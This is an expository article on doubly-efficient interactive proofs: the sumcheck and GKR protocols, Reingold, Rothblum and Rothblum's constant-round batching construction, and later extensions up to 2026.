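# Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs: The Work of Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum

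## How a weak verifier can check a powerful prover

A doubly-efficient interactive proof lets a slow computer, the verifier, check a long computation done by a faster, untrusted computer, the prover, without repeating it. The verifier tosses coins, questions the prover, and accepts or rejects the claimed result. "Doubly-efficient" means that the honest prover needs only polynomially more time than the computation itself (at most some fixed power of it), and the verifier needs far less time than the computation. In 2016 the computer scientists Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum built such proofs for a wide class of computations, using only a constant number of messages. Later work, such as *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), applies the idea to AI safety.

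### Interactive proofs and arguments

Suppose a client pays a server to search a large batch of radio-telescope recordings for artificial signals, and the server reports that there are none. The server could have pointed to a signal if it had found one, but it has no similar evidence to offer that there are none, so it could send this report without searching. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) raise this worry in *Delegating Computation* about SETI@home, a project that used volunteers' computers to scan radio data. The client could check the report by redoing the search, but a client able to do that would have had little reason to hire the server.

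In an interactive proof, both parties know the input and the claim ("this program, run on these recordings, finds nothing"). They exchange messages, and at the end the verifier accepts or rejects. Complexity theorists usually phrase the claim as "this input belongs to that set" and call the set a language. The protocol must meet two conditions:

- **Completeness.** If the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability. The usual definition asks for at least 2/3; in the protocols below it is 1.
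- **Soundness.** If the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability whatever the prover does. The usual definition lets a false claim through with probability at most 1/3.

The probabilities come from the verifier's coin tosses, so the client doesn't need to estimate how often servers cheat. If honest provers always pass, the client can also reduce the chance of accepting a false claim from up to 1/3 to less than one in three billion by running the protocol 20 times and rejecting unless every run accepts. A round is one message in each direction, though Thaler (2023), in *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, warns that many papers use the word for a single message.

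Soundness in this sense holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power. A protocol that is sound only against cheating provers with limited computing power is called an argument. Typically the prover could fool the verifier by breaking some cryptography, which people assume would take too long. Arguments can do things that proofs cannot, and most deployed systems use them, but the assumption sometimes fails. One common technique removes the interaction by replacing the verifier's coin tosses with the output of a hash function, a fixed scrambling procedure. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov found a practical attack on this technique in *How to Prove False Statements* (2025).

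### The sumcheck protocol

Most of what follows depends on one small protocol that Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in the early 1990s. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial's values over all inputs made of 0s and 1s. The arithmetic is modulo a prime, here 101, so we keep only the remainder after dividing by 101.

Let g(x, y) = 2x + 3xy. Its values at (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) are 0, 0, 2 and 5, so the true sum is 7. The prover claims that the sum is 7.

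1. The prover adds up g over y, leaving x open, and sends the result: g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + 5X = 7X. The verifier checks that this is a straight line, since g has degree 1 in each variable, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7.
2. The verifier picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 10, and works out 7 × 10 = 70. The claim about four values of g has now become a claim about two: g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) = 70.
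3. The prover sends g(10, Y) = 20 + 30Y. The verifier checks the values at 0 and 1: 20 + 50 = 70.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4. The prover's line gives 20 + 120 = 140, which is 39 modulo 101. The verifier computes g(10, 4) itself, also gets 39, and accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims 8. It cannot send 7X, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 7, so it has to send some other line, perhaps 8X. Two different lines agree at no more than one of the 101 points (these two agree only at 0), so the verifier picks such a point with probability at most 1/101. If it does, the prover is left with a true claim and can behave honestly from there on, and the verifier accepts the false sum. Otherwise the prover has to defend another false claim. If the verifier picks 10, for example, the line 8X gives 80 where the true value is 70, and the prover has to defend 80. It might send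 20 + 40Y, which passes the check (20 + 60 = 80) but agrees with the true line only at 0. If the verifier then picks 4, the false line gives 79 and g gives 39, so the verifier rejects. Over both rounds, the prover's chance of getting the false sum accepted is at most 2/101.

The prover must send its polynomial before it learns which point the verifier will pick. If it knew beforehand that the verifier would pick 10, it could send 59 + 92X. The values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to 8 modulo 101, and its value at 10 is 70, the true value. The verifier must also check the degree. If the prover could send a polynomial of any degree, it could choose one that agrees with 7X everywhere except at 0, and the verifier would almost never notice.

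The verifier saves nothing when the sum has only four terms, but a sum over m variables has 2^m terms, and the verifier needs only m rounds and one evaluation of g. For 30 variables, that means 30 short rounds and one evaluation instead of about a billion evaluations. MIT's *SumCheck* (2026), a set of lecture notes, shows that if g has degree at most d in each variable and the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, the verifier accepts a false claim with probability at most md/p. Thaler notes that practical systems usually use number systems with at least 2^128 elements, which makes this probability negligible.

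### What IP = PSPACE costs the prover

We can express questions about computation as sums of this kind by translating logic into arithmetic. If 1 means true and 0 means false, "a and b" is the product ab, and "not a" is 1 − a. This turns a logical formula into a polynomial, and the number of inputs that make the formula true is the sum of the polynomial over all 0/1 inputs.

Adi Shamir went much further, showing that a polynomial-time verifier can check any computation that needs only a polynomial amount of memory, even one that takes exponentially many steps because it tries every possibility in turn and reuses the same memory. Conversely, any problem that has an interactive proof can be solved in polynomial memory. Together, these results give the theorem IP = PSPACE, where IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs and PSPACE is the class of problems solvable in polynomial memory.

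The verifier's time is polynomial in n, the length of the input, and S, the memory that the computation uses. The honest prover's time is about 2^(S log S). A laptop can run a program that takes a million steps and uses 1,000 bits of memory in an instant, but proving its result this way would take around 2^10,000 steps, leaving constants aside. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE*, call such proof systems "completely impractical". Berger, Goyal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* that researchers at the time of the original work cared about what proof systems could establish at all, and they imagined an all-powerful prover. A client hiring a real server can't use such a system, which raises the question of whether proving has to be harder than computing.

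### The Goldwasser–Kalai–Rothblum protocol

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum showed that for many computations the prover does not need unlimited computing power. Their paper began the study of interactive proofs in which the honest prover also has to be efficient. Its subtitle, "Interactive Proofs for Muggles", refers to the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

They describe the computation as a circuit made of layers of gates, with the input at the bottom and the output at the top. Each gate adds or multiplies two values from the layer below. The number of layers, called the depth D, measures how long the computation would take if all the gates in a layer worked at once.

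MIT's *GKR Protocol* (2026), named after the three authors' initials, starts from a simple but unreliable protocol. The verifier asks the prover for the two values that feed the output gate and checks that they fit the claimed output. If they fit but the output is wrong, at least one of the values is wrong too. The verifier guesses which one, asks for the values that feed that gate, and repeats this down to the input, which it knows. It catches a cheating prover only if every guess is right, which can have a probability as low as 2^−D for a circuit with D layers, or about one in a million for 20 layers.

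To avoid this, the verifier asks about a whole layer at once. Suppose a layer has two gates with values 1 and 0. Exactly one straight line takes the value 1 at 0 and the value 0 at 1, namely 1 − X. If the prover pretends that both values are 1, its line is the constant 1. Modulo 101, the two lines agree at X = 0 and differ at the other 100 points, so a lie about a single gate changes the value at almost every point. For larger layers, the line becomes a polynomial in several variables, called the layer's low-degree extension, and a lie about one gate still changes the value at almost every point if the number system is large enough.

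Every claim in the protocol now has the form "the polynomial of this layer has the value v at the point z". The first one concerns the output. To replace a claim about one layer with a claim about the layer below, the parties take three steps:

1. They write v as a sum. The polynomial's value at z is a weighted sum of the layer's gate values, and each gate value comes from two gates below. So v is a sum over all combinations of one gate and two lower gates, in which a wiring factor (1 if those two really feed that gate, 0 if not) removes the combinations that do not occur in the circuit.
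2. They run the sumcheck protocol on this sum. At the end the verifier needs the value of the summed polynomial at one random point. To compute it, the verifier needs the lower layer's polynomial at two points, and the prover supplies these two values.
3. A further short exchange merges the two new claims into one. (In MIT's version the parties keep two claims, and the verifier reuses its random numbers so that two do not become four.)

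If the prover lied about the upper layer, then except with small probability its claim about the lower one is also false. This continues down to the input, where the verifier can check the claim itself. An example from MIT uses the circuit (x₁ + x₂) + x₂x₃ modulo 17 on the input 1, 0, 1. After the first sumcheck, the verifier holds two claims, that the middle layer's polynomial equals 9 at (7, 11) and that it equals 12 at (2, 13). At the bottom layer the polynomial is 1 − u₂, where u₂ is the second coordinate, and the verifier can evaluate it alone.

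The verifier still needs the wiring factors, which describe the circuit, but it has no time to read the whole circuit. The theorem therefore covers circuits regular enough for a program with very little memory to print them out. The prover computes the wiring values for these circuits and proves them correct with a simpler instance of the same protocol. If a circuit is irregular, the verifier can prepare the wiring values before it sees the input, but this takes about as much work as running the circuit, and Goldwasser and colleagues stress that the preparation can be used only once.

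The prover's time is polynomial in the number of gates in the circuit. For a circuit of depth D and an input of length n, the communication is about D and the verifier's time is about n + D, up to logarithmic factors. If the circuit has a million gates in 20 layers, the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input.

### Long sequential computations

The verifier saves time only if the circuit is shallow. In many programs, each step needs the result of the step before. If such a program takes T steps, a circuit that follows it step by step has at least about T layers. The verifier's time grows with the number of layers, so it saves no time compared with running the program itself.

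A shallower circuit does exist. A configuration is a full snapshot of the machine at one step (memory, internal state, head positions), and with S bits of memory there are about 2^S of them. A circuit can work out where each configuration leads after one step, then after two, four, eight and so on, reaching T steps after few doublings. But the prover has to evaluate this circuit for all 2^S configurations. The prover's time is then a polynomial in n times 2^S, according to *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2020), the revised version of their 2016 paper. That is practical when S is about log n, but for the program with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory it means at least 2^1,000 steps.

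The options for a computation with T steps and memory S were therefore these (logarithmic factors left out; "poly" stands for some fixed power):

| Protocol | Honest prover's time | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP = PSPACE | about 2^(S log S) | n + poly(S) | poly(S) |
| 2008 protocol, step-by-step circuit | poly(T) | at least about T | at least about T |
| 2008 protocol, shallow circuit | poly(n) × 2^S | n + poly(S) | poly(S) |

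Arguments had avoided this trade-off since 1992. Joe Kilian's argument handles any polynomial-time computation in four messages, however much memory the computation uses. It assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and a prover who could might be able to cheat.

For proofs without such assumptions, Reingold and colleagues ask two questions: which computations have doubly-efficient interactive proofs, and which have interactive proofs with a constant number of rounds, little communication and a fast verifier. The second question was poorly understood even for provers allowed exponential time. The number of rounds matters because each exchange on a real network means waiting for a reply. Both earlier protocols need more rounds as the memory or the depth grows.

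## The 2016 theorem and how its protocol works

At the STOC conference in 2016, Reingold and colleagues presented a protocol that partly answers both questions. It covers computations that run in polynomial time and use little memory. The journal version of the paper came out in 2021.

### What the theorem guarantees

Take any computation that runs in time polynomial in n and uses memory S, and choose any constant δ between 0 and 1. The computation then has an interactive proof with these properties:

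- The number of rounds is constant. It depends on δ but not on the length of the input.
- The parties exchange about poly(S) × n^δ bits.
- The honest prover's time is polynomial in n.
- The verifier's time is about n + poly(S) × n^δ, leaving out logarithmic factors.
- The verifier always accepts a true claim from the honest prover. It accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/2, however much computing power the prover has.

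The theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. The parties can reduce the 1/2 by repetition, and running the copies side by side adds no rounds.

The verifier's time stays close to n only if S is small. Goldreich (2017), in *On Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proof Systems*, puts the limit at about the square root of n, because poly(S) is roughly S². For an input of a million symbols, the memory S can be up to about 1,000 bits.

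For the program with a million steps and 1,000 bits of memory, the provers in both earlier protocols needed at least 2^1,000 steps. The new prover needs T^(1+O(δ)) steps times a polynomial in S, where T is a million and S is 1,000, and the number of rounds no longer grows with the memory. The 2008 protocol is still the better choice for shallow circuits that need a lot of memory, and Goldreich notes that neither theorem is a special case of the other.

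### How close the theorem is to optimal

Some dependence on S is unavoidable. For any interactive proof, a machine can determine whether some prover strategy would succeed by going through all possible exchanges one at a time and reusing its memory. This requires little more memory than the verifier and the messages do. So if a computation requires memory S, the communication and verifier memory in any interactive proof for it can together be smaller than S by at most a polynomial factor.

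The argument that the factor n^δ is needed rests on a conjecture. A standard technique reduces any constant number of rounds to two messages but raises the amount of communication to a constant power. If the factor were smaller than every fixed power of n, the resulting protocol would let a verifier check every polynomial-time, low-memory computation with two short messages in nearly linear time. Reingold and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that no such general speed-up exists.

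Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum see hope for reducing the number of rounds, which is (1/δ)^O(1/δ) and so rises very steeply as δ shrinks.

There is also a limit on which computations can have doubly-efficient proofs. Any problem with such a proof has a fast randomized algorithm, which plays both the prover and the verifier. It also has an algorithm that uses almost linear memory, which goes through all the exchanges as above. These are two different algorithms, but the 2016 theorem requires a single algorithm that is fast and uses little memory. Goldreich listed it as an open problem whether doubly-efficient proofs exist for problems that have only the two separate algorithms.

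### Cutting a long computation into pieces

The prover claims that, on a given input, the machine goes from configuration u to configuration v in T steps. The construction starts with a protocol for very short computations and repeatedly turns it into a protocol for computations k times as long. The verifier can check a single step without a proof. With k = 10,000, the protocol covers 10,000 steps after one extension, 100 million after two, and a trillion after three.

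Suppose the parties already have a protocol for checking computations of 100 million steps and want to check one of a trillion steps. The prover first sends the k − 1 = 9,999 intermediate configurations that the machine passes through, one after every 100 million steps. Each configuration is short because the machine uses little memory. These configurations split the long claim into k = 10,000 shorter ones, each about the steps from one configuration to the next, and the long claim is true if all the shorter ones are.

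If the verifier now runs the old protocol on every short claim, it does 10,000 times the work to check a computation 10,000 times as long, so it has gained nothing. Checking only a few claims is unreliable because a cheating prover needs just one false claim. Suppose the machine is searching the radio recordings and finds a signal during piece 4,217. The prover can erase the record of it from the configuration it sends at the end of that piece and compute honestly from there on. The final configuration then shows no signal, and 9,999 of the 10,000 claims are true. A verifier that picks 100 of them at random finds the false one 1% of the time.

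The verifier therefore needs a way to check all k claims together with much less than k times the work of checking one, and it must still reject if even one claim is false. Most of the paper is about this problem, called batch verification.

### A checksum that commits the prover

Reingold and colleagues first explain the idea for claims with written proofs. They assume that every true claim has exactly one correct proof, a string of bits, and that a false claim has none. They also assume that the verifier can test a proof by reading it at a few random places. Complexity theorists have constructed such proofs, called probabilistically checkable proofs, but the test works only if the whole proof is fixed before the verifier chooses where to read.

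The 10,000 proofs form the rows of a table. Sending the whole table would take too much communication. If the verifier picked a few columns and asked only for their entries, the prover would know which places the verifier would read, and it could make up entries for the false claim that pass the test.

So the prover has to send something about the whole table beforehand. In the simplest version it sends one bit for each column, the column's parity, which is 1 if the column contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. This checksum is only as long as a single proof. The exchange then goes as follows:

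1. The prover sends the checksum.
2. The verifier picks a few columns at random.
3. The prover sends all 10,000 entries in each of these columns.
4. The verifier tests every row on these entries, and checks that the parity of each column agrees with the checksum.

Suppose that one claim is false and the prover fills in all the other rows correctly. The checksum then determines every entry in the false row. In a table of three rows, for example, if the correct entries of the two true rows in one column are 1 and 0 and the checksum bit is 1, the third entry has to be 0. By sending the checksum, the prover therefore commits to one complete proof for the false claim before it learns which columns the verifier will pick. The verifier's test was designed for proofs fixed in advance, and it catches the false proof.

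However, the errors from two false claims can cancel. Suppose the last two claims are the same false claim, and the prover leaves both rows out of the checksum. Once it knows the columns, it makes up entries that pass the test and puts them in both rows. Each pair of equal bits adds an even number of 1s, so the parities still agree and the verifier accepts.

A longer checksum, based on error-correcting codes, commits the prover as long as it departs from the correct proofs in at most d rows. This checksum has about d log k bits per column. For k = 10,000 and d = 100, that is about 1,300 bits, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for the full column. To commit a prover that lies in any number of rows, the checksum would have to be as long as the table.

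### Forcing a cheating prover to lie more often

If a prover with one false claim lies in at most 100 rows, the longer checksum commits it and the verifier's test catches it. To pass the test, the prover has to lie in more than 100 rows, nearly all of which belong to true claims. Reingold and colleagues call this step deviation amplification.

With lies in so many rows, the verifier can easily find one by sampling. In one more exchange, it picks rows at random and asks for their complete proofs. If the prover lied in a chosen row, the correct proof contradicts the entries it gave earlier, and the verifier recognizes any other proof as wrong. If 100 of 10,000 rows contain lies, each pick has a 1% chance of hitting one, so 500 picks miss them all with probability 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

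Instead of 10,000 proofs, the parties have then sent 500 complete proofs, the entries in a few columns, and a checksum about as long as 1,300 proofs. A larger d makes the checksum longer but the sample smaller, because the verifier has to sample about k/d rows. The two balance when d is √k, and the total is then about √k proofs, apart from the column entries.

The protocol also works if more than d of the claims are false to begin with, because the sample will probably include a false one, and the prover has no correct proof to send for it.

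### Why there must be only one way to prove a claim

The sampling step assumes that a true claim has only one correct proof. If it had several, the prover could choose among them after seeing the verifier's columns. When the verifier later asked for a row's complete proof, the prover could send a correct one that matched its earlier entries, and the verifier would find nothing wrong. The method therefore doesn't extend to claims with several correct proofs.

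A probabilistically checkable proof that a machine went through 100 million steps correctly is longer than the computation, so written proofs are no use for the claims we want to check. The parties instead use the interactive proof from the previous extension, and each row of the table now holds the prover's messages in one conversation. In every round, the prover works out its next message in all k conversations and sends only a checksum of these messages. The verifier then tosses its coins for that round and uses the same coins in all k conversations. As in the sumcheck protocol, the prover must commit to its messages before it sees the coins.

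For interactive proofs, the condition that there is only one correct proof becomes the condition that the prover has only one correct strategy. An unambiguous interactive proof prescribes the prover's message at every point, and if the prover sends anything else, the verifier will probably reject, even when the claim is true. If the claim is false, the prover is supposed to begin by telling the verifier to reject.

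The sumcheck protocol is unambiguous. In the earlier example, the true sum was 7 and the honest prover sent the line 7X. A prover could instead send 1 + 5X, whose values at 0 and 1 also add up to 7. But modulo 101 the two lines agree only at 51, so unless the verifier picks 51, the prover who started with a true claim now has to defend a false one. The 2008 protocol is also unambiguous. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the verifier of a claim without revealing anything else, are ambiguous by design, because their provers choose at random among many acceptable messages.

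Sampling is harder for conversations than for written proofs because the prover knows all the coins by the time the verifier picks its rows. The prover may then be able to invent a complete conversation that fits both the coins and its earlier entries, just as a sumcheck prover could cheat if it knew the verifier's next pick. So the verifier asks for the whole conversation and then restarts it from every round with fresh coins. If the prover first departed from the prescribed strategy in round 3, the copy that continues from its round-3 message is an ordinary run in which the prover has just departed, and the verifier will probably reject it. A protocol with ℓ rounds needs ℓ copies, which the parties can run at the same time.

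### Repeating the trick

The parties can avoid running this test on every sampled row by applying the checksum and the sampling again, because the sampled rows are themselves a batch of claims, at least one of which is probably false. Each repetition divides the number of rows by about d. With d = 10, and leaving constants aside, 10,000 rows become 1,000, then 100, then 10, and the parties test only the last 10 in full. Each repetition also multiplies the work in the conversation to be tested by about ℓ, so the number of repetitions has to stay small.

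If d = k^τ for a small constant τ, the number of levels is a constant that depends on τ. Batching k claims then multiplies the communication by only about k^τ, the honest prover's work by about k, and the number of rounds by a constant. The prover has to do k times the work because the computation is k times as long.

Repeated batching would still make the verifier too slow. For each entry it would read in a single conversation, it now has to read the corresponding entry in all k, so the amount it reads and its running time grow by a factor of at least k with each extension. With k = 10,000, three extensions would multiply both by at least a trillion, which is the length of the computation.

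Each batching step is therefore followed by a step that reduces the verifier's reading. The idea is to hand the verifier's own checking over to the prover:

1. The parties hold the batched conversation, but the verifier stops before reading the messages.
2. The prover sends a list of the symbols that the verifier would have read.
3. The prover sends a step-by-step record of the computation by which the verifier would have reached its decision.
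4. The parties use the sumcheck protocol to confirm that the record contains no wrong step and ends in acceptance, and that the list agrees with the actual messages.

The prover writes the list and the record as low-degree polynomials, like the layers in the 2008 protocol. Checking that would have taken the verifier V steps now takes about a small power of V, while the prover's messages grow by a polynomial in V. The construction batches, then reduces, and repeats this until the protocol covers all T steps.

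This alternation explains why the protocol needs so many rounds. The construction sets k to T^δ, so it needs 1/δ extensions, and each one multiplies the number of rounds by c/δ² for some constant c. Even if c were 1, there would be 9³ = 729 rounds for δ = 1/3 and 100^10, or 10^20, for δ = 1/10. The number of rounds doesn't grow with the input length, but for small δ it is too large for anyone to run the protocol over a network.

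### Interactive oracle proofs

Both steps use conversations in which the verifier reads only a few symbols of the prover's messages. Reingold and colleagues called these probabilistically checkable interactive proofs. Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner (2016) independently defined an equivalent notion in *Interactive Oracle Proofs*, and the name in their title is now the usual one.

An interactive oracle proof can't be fully unambiguous, since a verifier that reads only a few symbols will usually miss a change to a single one. The construction therefore considers only provers whose messages are tables of values of low-degree polynomials. Two different low-degree polynomials take different values on most inputs, so a few readings are enough to tell them apart. In the finished protocol, the verifier reads every message in full and checks that it has this form. This doesn't take too long, because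 by then the messages are short compared with the computation.

Ben-Sasson and colleagues used interactive oracle proofs differently, giving a general method for turning them into non-interactive arguments in which a hash function replaces the verifier's coins. Chiesa and Yogev later proved a converse in *Barriers for Succinct Arguments in the Random Oracle Model*. If we model the hash function as perfectly random, every argument that is much shorter than the computation it checks can be turned into an interactive oracle proof.

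### Applications

The most direct application is delegating low-memory computations to a server, with a number of exchanges that doesn't depend on the size of the job. Reingold and colleagues derive several other results from the theorem:

- **Short zero-knowledge proofs.** Suppose the prover knows a secret solution to a problem, and checking a solution takes little memory. The prover sends the solution in sealed form, using a cryptographic commitment, and the parties run the 2016 protocol with the prover's answers sealed as well. At the end, the prover shows in zero knowledge that the verifier would have accepted the sealed answers. This last proof is cheap because the verifier does so little work. The number of rounds is constant, and the communication is not much longer than the solution. Unlike the theorem itself, this application needs a cryptographic assumption, namely that some functions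 are easy to compute and hard to invert.
- **Randomized computations.** Earlier doubly-efficient proofs covered only deterministic programs. A pseudorandom generator due to Noam Nisan lets a program with T steps and memory S run on only about S log T truly random bits, with a small additional error. The verifier tosses these bits and sends them to the prover, and with the bits fixed the program is deterministic.
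- **Checking without reading the whole input.** In an interactive proof of proximity, the verifier reads only part of the input and has to reject only inputs that are far from every correct one. For computations with very little memory, the theorem gives such proofs with a constant number of rounds, in which the verifier reads slightly more than √n symbols of the input.

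## What has been proved since 2016

The 2016 theorem guarantees a constant number of rounds for computations that run in polynomial time. A program with polynomial memory can run much longer. With 1,000 bits of memory, it can pass through about 2^1,000 configurations before it has to repeat one. Researchers have since studied how many steps T such a program can take while the verifier's time stays polynomial in the input length n and the prover's time stays polynomial in T.

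### How far each theorem reaches

The general form of the 2016 theorem lets δ shrink as n grows. The verifier's time is about n + T^O(δ) × poly(S), so δ has to be about log n / log T to keep it polynomial in n. For T = n^20, δ has to be about 1/20. The theorem covers T up to n^((log n)^ε) for a small constant ε, and 1/δ is then about (log n)^ε. The constant ε has to be small because the theorem requires a fixed power of 1/δ to be at most log T. The number of rounds is (1/δ)^O(1/δ), so for T this large it grows with n instead of staying constant.

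Berger and colleagues raised the limit to n^O(√(log n / log log n)) in 2025, and Chen and colleagues raised it to n^O(log n) in June 2026. For an input of 2^20 symbols, or about a million, the limits are these (constants ignored, and ε set to 0.1 for illustration):

| Theorem | Exponent of n | Steps T |
|---|---|---|
| Reingold and colleagues | 20^0.1 ≈ 1.3 | 2^27 |
| Berger and colleagues | √(20/4.3) ≈ 2.2 | 2^43 |
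| Chen and colleagues | 20 | 2^400 |

All three theorems cover every fixed power of n, so the two small exponents only show how slowly the first two limits grow. The honest prover has to carry out the computation, and no computer could take 2^400 steps. The 2016 theorem still has an advantage in rounds, because the 2026 protocol needs 2^O(√log T) of them, which grows with the input even when T is polynomial.

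### Batching claims that have a single witness

Part of the newer method comes from work on simpler claims. NP is the class of claims that have a short proof, called a witness, that a verifier can check in polynomial time. UP is the class of NP claims that never have more than one witness. For example, the claim that a number is the product of two primes has only one witness if we list the smaller prime first.

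If each witness has m bits, sending the witnesses for k claims takes k × m bits. In 2016 Reingold and colleagues batched UP claims with about k + poly(m) bits, up to logarithmic factors. In 2018 the same three researchers removed the k term. In 2020 Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum reduced the total to m times a power of log k, so verifying a large batch takes little more communication than sending a single witness. The honest prover runs in polynomial time given the witnesses.

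The 2020 protocol treats the k witnesses as the rows of a table. A shallow circuit can check all the rows at once, and the prover and verifier run the 2008 protocol on this circuit, although the verifier has not seen the table. The 2008 protocol ends with a claimed value for the table's low-degree extension at one point, which the verifier keeps as a constraint on the table. If one of the k claims is false, no table satisfies the circuit, so any particular table probably violates the constraint.

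Many parallel runs give many constraints. With 10,000 claims, each with a 1,000-bit witness, fewer than 2^10,133 tables differ from the correct one in at most 10 rows. If a particular table satisfies the constraints from each run with probability at most 1/2, then after 10,200 runs the chance that any of these tables satisfies every constraint is below 2^−60. Satisfying the constraints would therefore almost certainly require changing more than 10 rows of the correct table. Once the table is this far from satisfying them, another protocol can replace the constraints with new ones on about a tenth of the rows. The parties repeat both steps until few rows remain, and the prover sends those.

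This does not directly help with long computations, which have no short witnesses. Reingold and colleagues write that they do not know how to use the 2018 method to improve their proofs for low-memory computations.

### Batching conversations more cheaply

Berger and colleagues adapted the 2020 method to interactive proofs. This setting has no table of witnesses, so they use the 2016 protocol's checksums over k conversations, then reduce the number of conversations with a generalized version of the 2020 method.

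Suppose the protocol to be batched has ℓ rounds of a bits each. The 2016 method needs at least (poly(a) × k^ε + k) × ℓ^(1/ε) bits in total, for a small constant ε. The 2025 method needs about ℓ rounds of a × ℓ + poly(ℓ) bits each, ignoring powers of log k, so its communication grows only linearly in a.

This explains the 2025 limit. Suppose each extension makes the computation n times as long, so that r extensions reach n^r steps. Each extension multiplies the number of rounds by a power of log n, and the length of the messages by the number of rounds so far. Ignoring constants, the messages grow by a factor of log n, then (log n)², then (log n)³, and by about (log n)^(r²/2) in total after r extensions. Their length stays polynomial in n as long as r is at most about √(log n / log log n), which is the exponent in the theorem.

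### Proofs of proximity and the 2026 protocol

Chen and colleagues batch the computations themselves, so the rows of their table hold machine configurations instead of conversations. A deterministic machine has only one sequence of configurations from a given start, so each row has only one correct version. The protocol to be batched therefore no longer has to be unambiguous.

Their main tool is the interactive proof of proximity, whose verifier reads only part of the input. If at least d symbols would have to change to give the input the claimed property, the verifier rejects with high probability whatever the prover does. The verifier need not reject an input that requires fewer changes, because a verifier that skips most of the input could easily miss a single wrong symbol. For properties that a shallow circuit can check, the 2020 construction uses about d bits of communication, and its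 verifier reads about n/d of the input's n symbols. Chen and colleagues use a version that counts rows of a table instead of symbols. With 10,000 rows and d = 100, the verifier reads about 100 rows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The protocol starts with k claims that a machine goes from one configuration to another in T steps. Each row of the table lists the configurations that divide one claim into p equal pieces. In the correct table, the intermediate configurations are those that the machine really reaches, even if the claim is false. The parties then take four steps:

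1. The prover sends checksums of the columns. They commit it to one table as long as it lies in at most d rows.
2. The table turns k claims about T steps into kp claims about T/p steps. The parties run the same protocol on these shorter claims but stop before the verifier reads the table, which leaves the verifier with a test that the table has to pass. If an original claim is false, any table to which the prover has committed contains a false shorter claim and will probably fail.
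3. The parties run a proof of proximity for the claim that the correct table matches the checksums and passes the test. If the prover lied in more than d rows, the correct table is far from matching the checksums. Otherwise the only nearby table that matches them is the committed one, which fails the test. In both cases the correct table is far from meeting the two conditions, so the proof of proximity will probably end with a test that the correct rows fail. This test concerns only about k/d rows.
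4. The verifier does not have these rows. The parties therefore run the protocol again on the k/d claims to which they belong, with the new test as an extra condition.

The repetition ends when the claims are short enough for a shallow circuit to check them all, and the parties then use the 2008 protocol. If only a few rows remain while the claims are still long, the prover sends the whole table, and the parties continue with the shorter claims.

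Each run therefore starts two others, one with shorter claims and one with fewer claims. If the claims shrink to single steps after L divisions, there are about 4^L runs in total. A larger p reduces L but makes each run take more work. The two effects balance when p = 2^√(log T), which gives L = √(log T). The verifier's time is then polynomial in S and 2^√(log T).

If T = n^(log n), then log T = (log n)² and 2^√(log T) = 2^(log n) = n. In the example with 2^20 symbols and 2^400 steps, the parties cut each claim into 2^20 pieces and need 20 levels. If T were n^((log n)²), 2^√(log T) would be n^√(log n), which grows faster than any fixed power of n.

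The earlier proofs used batching as a black box, so they would work with any batching method. Suppose a method only doubled the communication, however many claims it batched. If each extension makes the computation n times as long, reaching n^r steps takes about r extensions, so the communication would grow by a factor of 2^r. This is polynomial in n only while r is at most about log n, so even this method would reach only n^O(log n) steps. Chen and colleagues point out that to go further, the communication for a whole batch would have to be only 1 + o(1) times that for a single claim, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero. They think such batching will be hard to build and that their direct construction is more promising.

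### Claims with several witnesses

All the efficient batching methods above require each claim to have a unique witness or a unique prover strategy. If the prover has unlimited time, the protocol behind IP = PSPACE can also batch NP claims with several witnesses, because checking many claims one after another takes little more memory than checking one. The difficulty is keeping the prover efficient when it already has the witnesses.

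Berger and colleagues cite a 2024 theorem as evidence that this is impossible for some NP claims. Suppose a set of NP claims has an efficient batch proof whose communication grows only by a power of log k. By the theorem, these claims also have a proof that hides which of several possible witnesses the prover used, even from a verifier with unlimited computing power. Intuitively, a short exchange about many witnesses can carry little information about any one of them. Berger and colleagues think some NP claims probably have no such proof, but nobody has proved this. The argument doesn't apply to UP claims, because they leave the prover no choice of witness to hide.

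### The exponential-time hypothesis

Reingold and colleagues also mention a barrier for single claims. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a formula whose clauses each have three variables. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999, states that for some constant ε > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

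An interactive proof with c bits of total communication yields an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in c. Suppose √n bits of communication were enough to verify that a formula with a single satisfying assignment is satisfiable, even though the assignment itself has n bits. Then an algorithm could decide in about 2^√n steps whether such a formula is satisfiable. A randomized reduction due to Valiant and Vazirani would extend this algorithm to all formulas, contradicting the hypothesis.

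This argument doesn't rule out a batch proof with about m + log k bits, because one can decide k claims with m-bit witnesses in about k × 2^m steps by trying every witness.

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis. OpenAI announced its result on October 26 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) the next day, with a proof formalized in Lean, a proof checker. Both algorithms count the satisfying assignments in 2^O(n log log n / √log n) steps, an exponent only slightly smaller than n.

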